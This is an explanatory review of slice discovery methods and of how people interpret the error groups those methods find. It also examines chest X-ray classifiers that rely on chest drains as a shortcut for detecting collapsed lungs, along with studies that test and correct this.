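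Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from clustering only errors. Weak slices are by definition more common among errors than in the whole dataset. If a slice made up 5% of the images and half the errors, about half of a random sample of errors would belong to it. However, groups that contain only errors can't show error rates. They wouldn't reveal, for example, that the model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds photographed on water.

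CB-SLICE's descriptions can be more revealing than a phrase from CLIP. One group consisted of land birds that the model mistook for water birds. CB-SLICE traced these errors largely to the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The watery background alone probably doesn't explain the errors, because the model was highly accurate on such photographs. The explanation based on size applies only to the concept bottleneck model. A developer debugging an ordinary network would first have to label concepts and train such a model, which might fail for different reasons than the original network.

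Other recent methods use models that process both images and text to supply the missing columns. HiBug2, as *GH-ESD* (2025) describes it, has such a model tag each object in an image, then searches for combinations of tags that occur with errors. Slice Finder does something similar with census records, but HiBug2's tags may be wrong. In the comparison by Konforti and colleagues, HiBug2's precision was between 20% and 60%. LADDER, according to *CASPER* (2026), retrieves sentences about attributes that contribute to errors, then uses similarity scores to estimate which images have each attribute. *GH-ESD* extends slice discovery to models that locate objects within an image, and criticises existing benchmarks for concentrating on whole images and simplified correlations. It cites the bird and face datasets as examples of such benchmarks, so CB-SLICE's high scores on them are not evidence that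 the general problem is close to solved.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) brings a person back into the search. The person labels texts chosen by the algorithm as inside or outside the weak slice, and the algorithm uses those labels to find more members. The method, tested on toxic-comment classification, needs far less labelling than describing every text would. But it works only if the person correctly understands what the members of the slice have in common.

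## Whether people draw correct conclusions from the groups an algorithm finds

A person still has to decide what a group found by a slice discovery method reveals about the model. When developers interpreted groups from their own methods, they rarely checked whether the model also did badly on other images that fitted their description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran what they believe was the first study to make that check. About four in ten of the claims that people based on groups from Domino and PlaneSpot were false, and the claims that best fitted the images were no more likely to be true than the others.

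### Fifteen readers and 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and did not plant any weaknesses in the network. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each, they gave Domino and PlaneSpot only the test photographs that contained the object, so every error was a failure to detect it. Both methods cluster images by their embeddings and by how the model handled them. For each object, the researchers took the four top-ranked groups from each method and made four more by randomly drawing images in which the network missed the object, which gave 60 groups.

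Fifteen computer-science students with some training or experience in machine learning each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. Each group appeared as a page of 20 images, with red borders around the ones the model missed. For each group, the student wrote one hypothesis about where the model fails, such as "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", and marked the images that fitted it. Three students reviewed each group, giving 180 hypotheses in total.

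A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object. Checking every giraffe photograph for people with food would have taken too long, so the researchers used CLIP to rank the photographs by similarity to the description, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They dropped any hypothesis with fewer than 15 matches, which left 136 hypotheses.

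Searching for photographs that match a text description seems to favour clear, unobstructed views, which are easier for the model to recognise. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs most similar to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Comparing search results with the whole class would therefore have hidden some real weaknesses, so Johnson and colleagues compared them with the 100 photographs that best matched the object's name.

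| | Random misses | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses checked | 51 | 41 | 44 |
| Correct | 18 (35%) | 20 (49%) | 32 (73%) |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

(The counts are the ones that fit the published percentages and standard errors. Those in the paper's appendix add up to 138.)

Only Domino's lead over the random misses was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's 14-point lead has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the study doesn't show whether PlaneSpot helps. Johnson, Cabrera and Plumb had developed PlaneSpot themselves, and it had beaten Domino in their earlier benchmark. Domino's 73% is the share of people's claims that were true, so it isn't directly comparable to the 36% of planted slices that Domino recovered in its developers' benchmark. A method could lead people to mostly true claims while missing most of a model's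 weaknesses.

The students found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot about equally easy to describe, and their descriptions fitted nearly the same number of images, so judging by coherence would not have separated the two methods. Across the 85 hypotheses from both methods, the rank correlation between the number of fitting images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Hypotheses whose descriptions fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all 85. With a sample this size, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3, but even then coherence would be a poor guide to the accuracy gap.

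The students also described the same group differently, much as researchers had disagreed about categories of text errors. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two methods (one was "broccoli on pizza"), and no two descriptions were equivalent for 30%. Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent, and Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator did. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 accepted pairs, so requiring both to accept a pair would have lowered the measured agreement among the students. But some differences were small. For example, the annotators were instructed to treat "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as distinct.

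### How an accurate description leads to a false claim

Suppose a company tests a detector on 1,000 photographs of stop signs, 100 of them taken in snow. The detector finds 80% of the signs in snow and 80% of the others, so snow makes no difference. A slice discovery method looks for groups of similar images with a high error rate. It can get an error rate of 100% by grouping the 20 missed signs in snow and leaving out the 80 that the detector found.

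| | Found | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow photographs in the group | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Other snow photographs | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| All snow photographs | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Photographs without snow | 720 | 180 | 80% |

An engineer who sees the group will write "stop signs in snow", which correctly describes all 20 images. The engineer then wrongly concludes that the detector does badly in snow, mistaking snow's share of the errors on the page for the error rate in snow. As a result, the company might spend a winter photographing road signs unnecessarily.

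Johnson and colleagues think this kind of selection explains why coherence didn't predict correctness. This is plausible because both methods use the model's errors to form groups, but the study didn't test it. A test would compare the model's accuracy on the images a student saw with its accuracy on the remaining images that fit the same description. Some of the false hypotheses may have been too broad, as "signs in snow" would be if the detector failed only when snow covered the sign.

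The instructions may also have encouraged mistakes. They told the students that each group was meant to correspond to a real weakness, and asked for a description that fitted as many of the images as possible. A student who noticed that the model had failed on all the dark images in a group and succeeded on all the bright ones was still supposed to describe what most of the images shared. Developers had proposed using the methods this way, so the study tested their advice fairly. A careful analyst who compared failures with successes might do better.

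Researchers still use coherence to decide which groups deserve attention. Konforti and colleagues suggest that developers using CB-SLICE start with the highest-scoring groups. The score favours groups whose members lie close together and consistently received the same wrong answer from the model, and it penalises very small groups. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so a group built from the 20 missed signs could score very well.

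### How far the study can be trusted

The researchers had to drop almost a quarter of the hypotheses: 9 of the 60 about random misses, 19 of the 60 about PlaneSpot's groups and 16 of the 60 about Domino's. Even if every dropped hypothesis about Domino's groups was false and every dropped one about random misses was true, a larger share would be correct for Domino's groups (53% of the 60) than for random misses (45%). For PlaneSpot's groups, the share could be anywhere from 33% to 65%, which overlaps with the range for random misses.

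The method of checking the hypotheses affected the results more. When Johnson and colleagues compared the matching images with the whole class, only 20% of the hypotheses about random misses, 41% of those about PlaneSpot's groups and 53% of those about Domino's were correct. When they instead searched for images closer to the description than to the object's name, the figures were 48%, 67% and 89%. In a trial on five descriptions, the model recognised the object in 47% of the matching images found by the first search and 30% of those found by the second. This 17-point difference is almost as large as the 20-point gap required for a hypothesis to count as correct. The order of the three conditions stayed the same throughout, so it is more reliable than any of the percentages.

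Small samples add further noise, since an accuracy measured on 15 images can have a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Some hypotheses must therefore have landed on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. This noise also weakens correlations, so the true correlation between coherence and correctness may be somewhat stronger than 0.08. The statistical tests treated the hypotheses as independent, but three students described each group and each student wrote 12 hypotheses, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

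The check may also have favoured Domino. Domino forms its groups in CLIP's embedding space, and the researchers used CLIP to search the same test photographs for matches. The paper doesn't mention removing the images that students had already seen. Searching for a description of a Domino group could easily have returned many of that group's own members, which Domino had selected for their errors. PlaneSpot doesn't use CLIP, so its groups had less of this advantage.

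Johnson and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over from students looking at giraffes to specialists such as doctors or content moderators. A radiologist would probably describe a group of X-rays better than a student could, but expertise can't fully make up for a misleading selection of images.

### Looking for counter-examples

Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should show people images that contradict their hypothesis. At the time, most tools for checking a hypothesis retrieved the images most similar to those that already supported it. Some of the students had asked for better tools, and one wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset to see how good the description was.

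The proposal draws on research into confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule and try to discover it by proposing other triples. Many suspect that the numbers must rise by two and test only triples such as 8, 10, 12. These also obey the real rule, that the numbers must rise, so testing them cannot reveal the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which studies the same tendency in language models, distinguishes bias in choosing evidence from bias in interpreting it. In slice discovery, the algorithm chooses the evidence, so even a reader who interprets it without bias can be misled.

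For the stop signs, the counter-examples would be snow photographs in which the detector found the sign. Seeing a few would make an engineer doubt the hypothesis, but they would exist even if it were true. A detector that found only 30 of the 100 signs in snow would still produce 30 counter-examples. To learn the error rate in snow, the engineer needs all the snow photographs or a random sample of them.

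### Collecting the whole slice

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemSlicer, a program that tries to find every text in a dataset that fits a stated hypothesis. In the paper's main example, a developer suspects that a toxicity classifier flags harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

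With SemSlicer, the developer enters the word "Muslim" and the program turns it into a yes-or-no question. In the best automatic version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight varied comments. These serve as examples for a smaller language model, Flan-T5-XXL, which then answers the question for every text in the dataset. The smaller model doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so the classifier's errors don't affect which comments the search finds.

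Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known, from four datasets. Its F1 score averaged 71.6% for the best automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the question. Keyword searches did much worse. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found 6% of the texts about location. A longer list of expressions, which the researchers wrote after reading 30% of the correct answers, found 65%.

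SemSlicer was less accurate on rare slices. For comments about men, which made up 2.5% of one dataset, its automatic version had an F1 of 30%. Faulty reference labels explain part of this. Yang and colleagues read 40 texts that, according to the reference labels, SemSlicer had wrongly included in four rare slices, and judged that 24 belonged there.

Even imprecise slices were good enough to show where a model was weak. In seven of the 26 true slices, the model was significantly less accurate than on the whole dataset. Testing it on SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all seven, with one false alarm. But texts that don't belong in a slice can distort its measured accuracy. The toxicity classifier was right on 87.3% of comments about women, compared with 93.5% of all comments. On SemSlicer's version of that slice, its accuracy was 89.4%, which understated the gap by about a third.

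The false alarm concerned texts about gay people in a test of hate-speech detection. The model classified 70.6% of these texts correctly, slightly above its average, but only 63.8% of the texts SemSlicer put in the slice. The model really was weak on the test's texts about trans people, with an accuracy of 53.3%. If SemSlicer had put both sets of texts in one slice, accuracy there would have been about 63% and the F1 score about 70%, almost exactly what Yang and colleagues report. SemSlicer probably included the texts about trans people, which made the model look weak on texts about gay people.

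The best automatic version of SemSlicer labelled 6,000 comments for one slice in about a quarter of an hour, at a cost of about $1.70. Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would have cost $432. This is cheap enough for a developer to revise a hypothesis after seeing the complete slice, as the only researcher in their case study did. The researcher had asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The texts of interest were about imbalances of power, and SemSlicer produced three new slices on that subject in seven minutes.

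For images, *GH-ESD* also begins with hypotheses proposed by a language model, such as "bicycle at night". A second model, which processes images and text, scores how well each object fits the hypothesis, whether or not the detector found it. GH-ESD keeps the hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises. On its developers' benchmark, 73% of the top ten members of its slices were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. However, GH-ESD looks for the steepest rise in any stretch of the ranking, and chance can easily produce a steep rise somewhere. The benchmark was unlikely to reveal this weakness, because its makers had replaced the detectors' outputs outside the known weak slices with correct ones.

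### Interfaces for examining errors

Many engineers don't check their hypotheses about why a model fails. For *VibE*, Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who develop image models at a technology company. They typically looked at some failures, thought of a cause, and then changed the model, the data or the metric without testing their idea. To check whether a model failed on photographs with hats, for example, they would have had to pick out those photographs by hand, because no label recorded hats.

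VibE is an interface that makes such checks easier. It shows the best and worst results in a group side by side, finds images by text search and compares their scores with those of the whole dataset. In one session, an engineer studying a model that generates views of household objects suspected that holes in the objects caused the errors in a group of containers. The first search found few objects with holes in that group. A new search for plant pots with holes returned 22 objects, including seven from the group. Without those seven, the group was no longer significantly worse than the dataset, and the engineer concluded that the holes could explain its errors. However, the engineer had changed the search until it found the group's worst results, and removing those would have improved the group's average whether or not holes caused the errors.

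VibE's search uses CLIP and handles negation poorly. This is a serious limitation because testing a hypothesis about hats requires comparing people wearing hats with people who aren't.

Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built a similar tool, *VISLIX*, partly in response to the study by Johnson and colleagues. One of the experts who tried it wanted to know whether snow made a car detector worse. The expert searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted a slider until the group contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. The detector's precision on this group was 0.38 and its recall was 0.27, compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 overall. The expert took this as a sign that snow can impair detection.

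The reported figures imply that the group contained only three correct detections. VISLIX's text search compares the query with written explanations that it generates only for errors, so the search can't return a car that the detector found. Correct detections enter the group only if they lie very close to one of the errors in the embedding space. Snow may well impair the detector, but this test would probably have given a low score even if snow had no effect, for the same reason as in the stop-sign example. The written explanations can also mislead. For one group of dog photographs, VISLIX suggested that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of the dog, but the detector had more likely found only part of a dog that they partly hid.

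Both tools also display images as points on a map, using a method that reduces long embeddings to two dimensions. *Model Literacy* (2026) argues that people need to understand such a method to interpret its patterns, and that evaluators may otherwise blame the interface for mistakes caused by misunderstanding the method. Distances between far-apart clusters on these maps are often unreliable, yet experts using both tools remarked on how far a group lay from the others.

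Most evaluations of such tools don't test whether people reach correct conclusions with them. Yuan et al. and Yan et al. each observed six experts and asked for their opinions. In *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden et al., 2025), 12 practitioners rated a dashboard that summarises language models' errors. Their average rating was 4.33 for its potential to reveal issues they would have overlooked and 3.83 for its trustworthiness. *HiBug2* (2025) reports which of two tools four practitioners preferred. In the study of *Divisi* (2025), a tool for exploring subgroups in data with many features, 13 practitioners thought aloud as they worked. The researchers found that the tool encouraged more thorough exploration, which also produces more chance findings.

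*Complex Cognition* (2026) reviews how researchers evaluate interfaces for data analysis and finds that they rely mainly on case studies and interviews. It argues that only experiments with users can reliably show that a tool improves people's analysis. An experiment on tools like VibE and VISLIX could follow Johnson and colleagues' design. Engineers would examine the same errors with and without the tool, and researchers would test every resulting hypothesis on images that were not selected for errors.

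## Collapsed lungs and chest drains, an explanation tested by changing the data

Researchers who work on chest X-rays have tested a proposal about why a model fails, in addition to where it fails, which is what the students in the study by Johnson and colleagues proposed. The X-ray research concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Some forms lead to circulatory and respiratory failure if untreated, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is clearly visible on later X-rays.

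Public datasets contain many of these later X-rays. ChestX-ray14, the most widely used, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, or between three and four per patient. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a report on a patient who already has a drain may still mention the pneumothorax. Between just under half and 80% of the dataset's pneumothorax images show a drain, depending on the estimate. A classifier helps these patients least, because a doctor has already found their collapsed lung, while a collapsed lung without a drain may have gone unnoticed.

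### What a radiologist found among the errors

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a case of hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subclasses, and a model may do much worse on some of them than its overall score suggests.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied an existing network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains, including those the network had classified correctly.

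The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random X-ray with a pneumothorax scores higher than a random one without it (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). A fuller version of the paper, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) under the same title, also reports the share of cases the model detects at a threshold where it wrongly flags half of the patients without a pneumothorax.

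| | All cases | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Cases detected | 94% | 99% | 85% |

At that threshold, the network missed 1% of the patients with a drain and 15% of those without. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that were right, was 90% for cases with drains and 60% for those without. The second difference is harder to interpret because predictive value also rises with the number of true cases, and more of the cases had drains.

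### How the test set hides the problem

An AUROC compares pairs of X-rays, one with the condition and one without. If both subclasses are compared with the same X-rays of unaffected patients, the overall AUROC is therefore an average of the two subclass scores, weighted by the share d of pneumothorax cases that have a drain:

overall AUROC = d × 0.94 + (1 − d) × 0.77

| Cases with a drain | Overall AUROC |
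|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.94 |

The network is the same in every row, so an emergency department looking for untreated cases should expect a score of 0.77, whatever the published score. The overall score can also obscure a decline on these cases. If an update lowered the score on untreated cases from 0.77 to 0.67, the overall score would fall by only 0.02 on a test set where 80% of cases have drains.

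Drawing more images at random from the same archive would make the sample more representative of the archive, but it wouldn't help, because the archive doesn't represent the patients who need a diagnosis. Once someone has labelled the drains, the simple remedy is to report the score for untreated patients separately.

The share of pneumothoraces with a drain also appears uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report 80% for the test set, but the published overall AUROC of 0.87 fits a share of about 60%, and the published detection rates imply about 64%. Counts in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) give 63% for the dataset's test split. This uncertainty affects any correction that weights treated and untreated patients, but not the gap between the two groups.

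### Three ways to look for hidden subclasses

Reading a model's outputs for patterns, as the radiologist did, is called error auditing. It takes much less work than labelling every conceivable subclass. However, it depends on what the auditor happens to notice, and a rare but dangerous subclass may hardly appear among the outputs.

In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label them in the test set. This gives a separate score for each subclass, but only for those the experts thought of, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried it on a network for hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. The network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 in the cervical location and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. About seven of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of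 the total.

They also tried it on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. The network's AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the network had learned from poor labels in that subclass. The disease is also hard to see, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this on the AUROC from the effect of the poor labels.

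The 2020 version includes an experiment that does isolate one cause, the scarcity of a subclass in the training data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%.

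The third approach, algorithmic measurement, was an early form of slice discovery. It clustered the network's embeddings within each class and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on MURA, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, although the network did far better on implants than on other abnormalities. Like later slice discovery methods, it finds only subgroups that the embedding separates.

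### Harder cases or a missing clue

The low score on untreated patients doesn't prove that the network relies on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces because they are subtle, so these cases could simply be harder.

A difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lower scores on cases without drains. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) recorded the size of 677 pneumothoraces from a Munich hospital, each affecting one lung. Drains were present in 75% of those under 1 cm wide, 78% of those from 1 to 2 cm and 72% of the larger ones, so the cases without drains were not noticeably smaller. Yet a network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.77 on cases with drains and 0.60 on those without. Scores also dropped when the comparison patients, who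 had no pneumothorax, had drains for other reasons, and a difference in difficulty between the pneumothoraces can't explain that drop.

Newer models that learn from both X-rays and text show a similar pattern. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models, and five did better when the patients with pneumothorax had drains. They also cite an earlier experiment in which classifiers still did well on chest X-rays with the lungs masked out, so those classifiers must have used something elsewhere in the image.

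For one of the six models, MedCLIP, Pedersen and colleagues found a gap of only 0.03 (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without) after training a new final layer on ChestX-ray14. This small gap is weak evidence that the model does not rely on drains, because the researchers seem to have compared patients with drains only with each other, and a drain cannot help a model distinguish between patients who all have one. Their drain labels for patients without pneumothorax are also doubtful. Another network produced these labels, and it reported drains in 46% of such X-rays, compared with 13% of the comparison patients in Munich. Three of the five images that the researchers checked by eye showed a drain but were labelled "no drain".

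### Balancing the drains between men and women

Chest X-ray classifiers often do better on one sex than on the other, and earlier researchers had found that training on equal numbers of men and women didn't remove the gap. Another study had ruled out breast shadows as the cause. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for an explanation with a slice discovery method that clusters the classifier's own embeddings. The best and worst groups it found contained different proportions of patients with drains. Further analysis showed that the classifier did badly on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. (One sentence in the paper describes the groups the other way round, but its figures support this reading.)

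A drain shortcut can produce a gap between the sexes if men and women have drains at different rates, as they do in CheXpert, another public dataset.

| Share with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A model that detected drains perfectly and ignored the lungs would have an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates in a column, or 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. It would look biased against men without using any information about anatomy, because more men than women have a drain for a reason other than a collapsed lung.

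Olesen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the test data. They trained the classifier on ten random splits of CheXpert and measured its AUROC separately for men and women. With the natural distribution of drains, the AUROCs differed significantly (p < 0.001). When they made drains equally common among the men and women in the test set, without retraining, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

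This experiment supports a causal explanation better than describing a slice does, because it tested a prediction that could have failed. If differences in anatomy had caused the gap, it should have remained after the drains were balanced, because neither the trained classifiers nor the patients' anatomy had changed.

It isn't conclusive, though, because a p-value above 0.1 doesn't show that the gap is zero. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, and if balancing meant leaving some of them out, a real gap would have become harder to detect. Removing the same number of images at random would show how much of the change was due to the smaller sample. The remaining gap, with its margin of error, would also be more informative than the p-value.

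Patients with drains differ from other patients in other ways, and balancing the data for drains may balance some of those differences too. Olesen and colleagues note that the best and worst groups also differed in patients' other diseases, which could explain part of the gap. Showing that the drain itself matters would require removing it from the image and changing nothing else. Some of the drain labels came from non-experts, and images on which labellers disagreed were excluded, so the labelled patients may not represent the rest.

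In the same paper, the researchers suspected that the model used heart-monitor cables as a shortcut for detecting atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. They labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst groups. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. A cable shortcut would produce exactly this pattern, but the researchers did not test the explanation by balancing the test set by cables. It also helped that cables are visible. The researchers would probably not have spotted scanner noise, which Halimi and colleagues looked for in the frequency spectrum.

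### Changing the training data or the scores

If a model relies on drains to detect a pneumothorax, training it on the location of the pneumothorax itself should improve detection in untreated patients. Rueckel and colleagues trained a network with the outline of every pneumothorax marked on the image. Compared with an earlier network, the gap between cases with and without drains shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, and the overall AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.88. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outlines, because the earlier network had outlines for about half of its positive images and the new one was also trained on images from several additional hospitals.

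Labelling the drains may also work. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Its AUROC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.986 without drains and 0.981 overall. Only 65 of the pneumothorax cases had no drain, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and nine of the paper's eleven authors worked for the vendor or were on secondment to it. Still, the result shows that a classifier can score well on untreated patients. Developers can also leave out all images with drains, as in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, but then nobody knows how the classifier performs on patients who have one.

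*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a clinician explains the problem in ordinary language and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, writes and tests the code. The clinician named drains as a likely shortcut. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent trained a drain detector on a small public dataset. It then retrained the pneumothorax model, using the detector's output to balance the training data and to penalise the model for retaining information about drains.

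The partial correlation between the model's pneumothorax predictions and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. More importantly, the AUROC for patients without drains rose in all five test cohorts, for example from 0.70 to 0.90 on X-rays from Nagoya in Japan. This is strong evidence that the original training had harmed performance on these patients, who matter most. The results don't show how much of the harm came from drains, because the agent also added general techniques against overfitting, which could have helped by themselves.

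Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the trained network alone and correct its scores. Suppose that three quarters of the patients with a drain in the training data have a pneumothorax, and one quarter of those without. A model that tries to give accurate probabilities will then start from 75% for one group and 25% for the other, before considering the lungs. To undo this, convert each score to odds and divide by the odds of a pneumothorax in that group:

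corrected odds = [r / (1 − r)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

Here r is the model's score and π is the share of the group with a pneumothorax. The result is the score the model should give if half of each group had a pneumothorax. A patient with a drain and a score of 60% has odds of 1.5, and dividing by 3 gives 0.5, or a probability of 33%. A patient without a drain and with a score of 40% has odds of 0.67, and dividing by 1/3 gives 2, or 67%. The patient without a drain now ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group, giving equal weight to patients with and without the disease.

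They built training sets from CheXpert in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had drains and 75% of the others did not. They tested the models on "aligned" comparisons, in which only the patients with pneumothorax have drains, and "misaligned" comparisons, in which only the others do.

| AUROC | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
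| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Before correction, DenseNet ranked a patient with only a drain above a patient with only a pneumothorax 77% of the time, so its near-perfect aligned score largely measured how well it found drains. The correction used only the network's existing outputs and the drain labels, so the network must have retained useful information about the lungs. For the other two models, both large pretrained networks with a new final stage, the misaligned score was higher than the aligned one after correction. The correction may have gone too far for these models and made drains count against a diagnosis.

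The test set contained only 100 images, so each AUROC was probably computed from about 50 and could be off by more than 0.1 either way. The drain labels came from a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84, although the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. The method also requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain. A hospital could do that easily, but it would be much harder to record a shortcut that nobody has identified.

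### Models that miss a whole diagnosis

An average can also hide poor performance on an entire class. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five small, openly available models that answer questions about medical images. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about ChestX-ray14 images. For each of seven findings, they used 432 images that showed it and 432 that didn't, spread evenly over both sexes and three age groups. They repeated the pneumothorax test on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists have outlined each pneumothorax.

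| | Accuracy, all findings | Pneumothoraces detected, ChestX-ray14 | Pneumothoraces detected, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 70% | 38% | 47% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62% | 67% | 86% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 0% | 0% |

(The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to nearly everything.)

Guessing would give 50%, so the averages for HuatuoGPT and Qwen hide less than the paper's title suggests. MedGemma is a better example of a misleading average. It scored highest overall but found far fewer pneumothoraces than Lingshu and wrongly reported atelectasis in 68% of the patients without it. The worst failures would have been much harder to see on an ordinary test set. In ChestX-ray14's test split, only 10.4% of the X-rays show a pneumothorax, so a model that always answers "no" is about 90% accurate.

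Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations. Qwen detected no pneumothoraces under four different wordings of the question, and none in a sample of 100 at full resolution. A version with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of 432. Both failing models also missed the 144 largest pneumothoraces in SIIM-ACR. The drain shortcut can't explain Qwen's answers either. Qwen reported a drain in 53% of a sample of 150 pneumothorax images, but a pneumothorax in none of them.

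Kale and Bajwa's own explanation is that the failing models represent the pneumothorax internally but suppress it in their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect pneumothorax from the numbers in each model's last layer. On SIIM-ACR, its AUROC was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT, well above chance. But the probe may have been detecting drains. When they limited the pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14 to those without a drain, the AUROC for both models fell to between 0.41 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing, although there were only 92 such images.

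Kale and Bajwa regard SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because its labels come from radiologists' outlines. Outlines make the labels more reliable, but they don't remove drains from the images, and Kina and Petersen found that a DenseNet trained on SIIM-ACR also learned the drain shortcut. The dataset is also less independent than Kale and Bajwa suggest, since Rueckel and colleagues report that the outlined SIIM-ACR images they used originally came from ChestX-ray14. Drain labels exist for many SIIM-ACR images, so researchers could repeat the probe on those without drains.

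## Tracing a group of errors to its cause in the training data

The researchers who balanced chest drains between men and women could test their explanation because they already suspected the drains. An analyst who starts with only a group of errors must first find a possible cause. The statement "the network misses collapsed lungs without a drain" can contain three claims: that the network missed certain X-rays, that those X-rays show no drain, and that the missing drain made the network fail. The analyst can check the first claim against correct labels and the second by looking at the images, but needs an experiment to test the third.

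How similar two errors look is a poor guide to whether they have the same cause. Suppose a hospital uses a hip-fracture model trained elsewhere. The model could fail on two X-rays that look the same to a doctor, one because it came from a scanner unlike those used for the training data and the other because the training data contained few patients of that kind. The same scanner could also cause errors on X-rays that look very different, such as those of a child and an old man.

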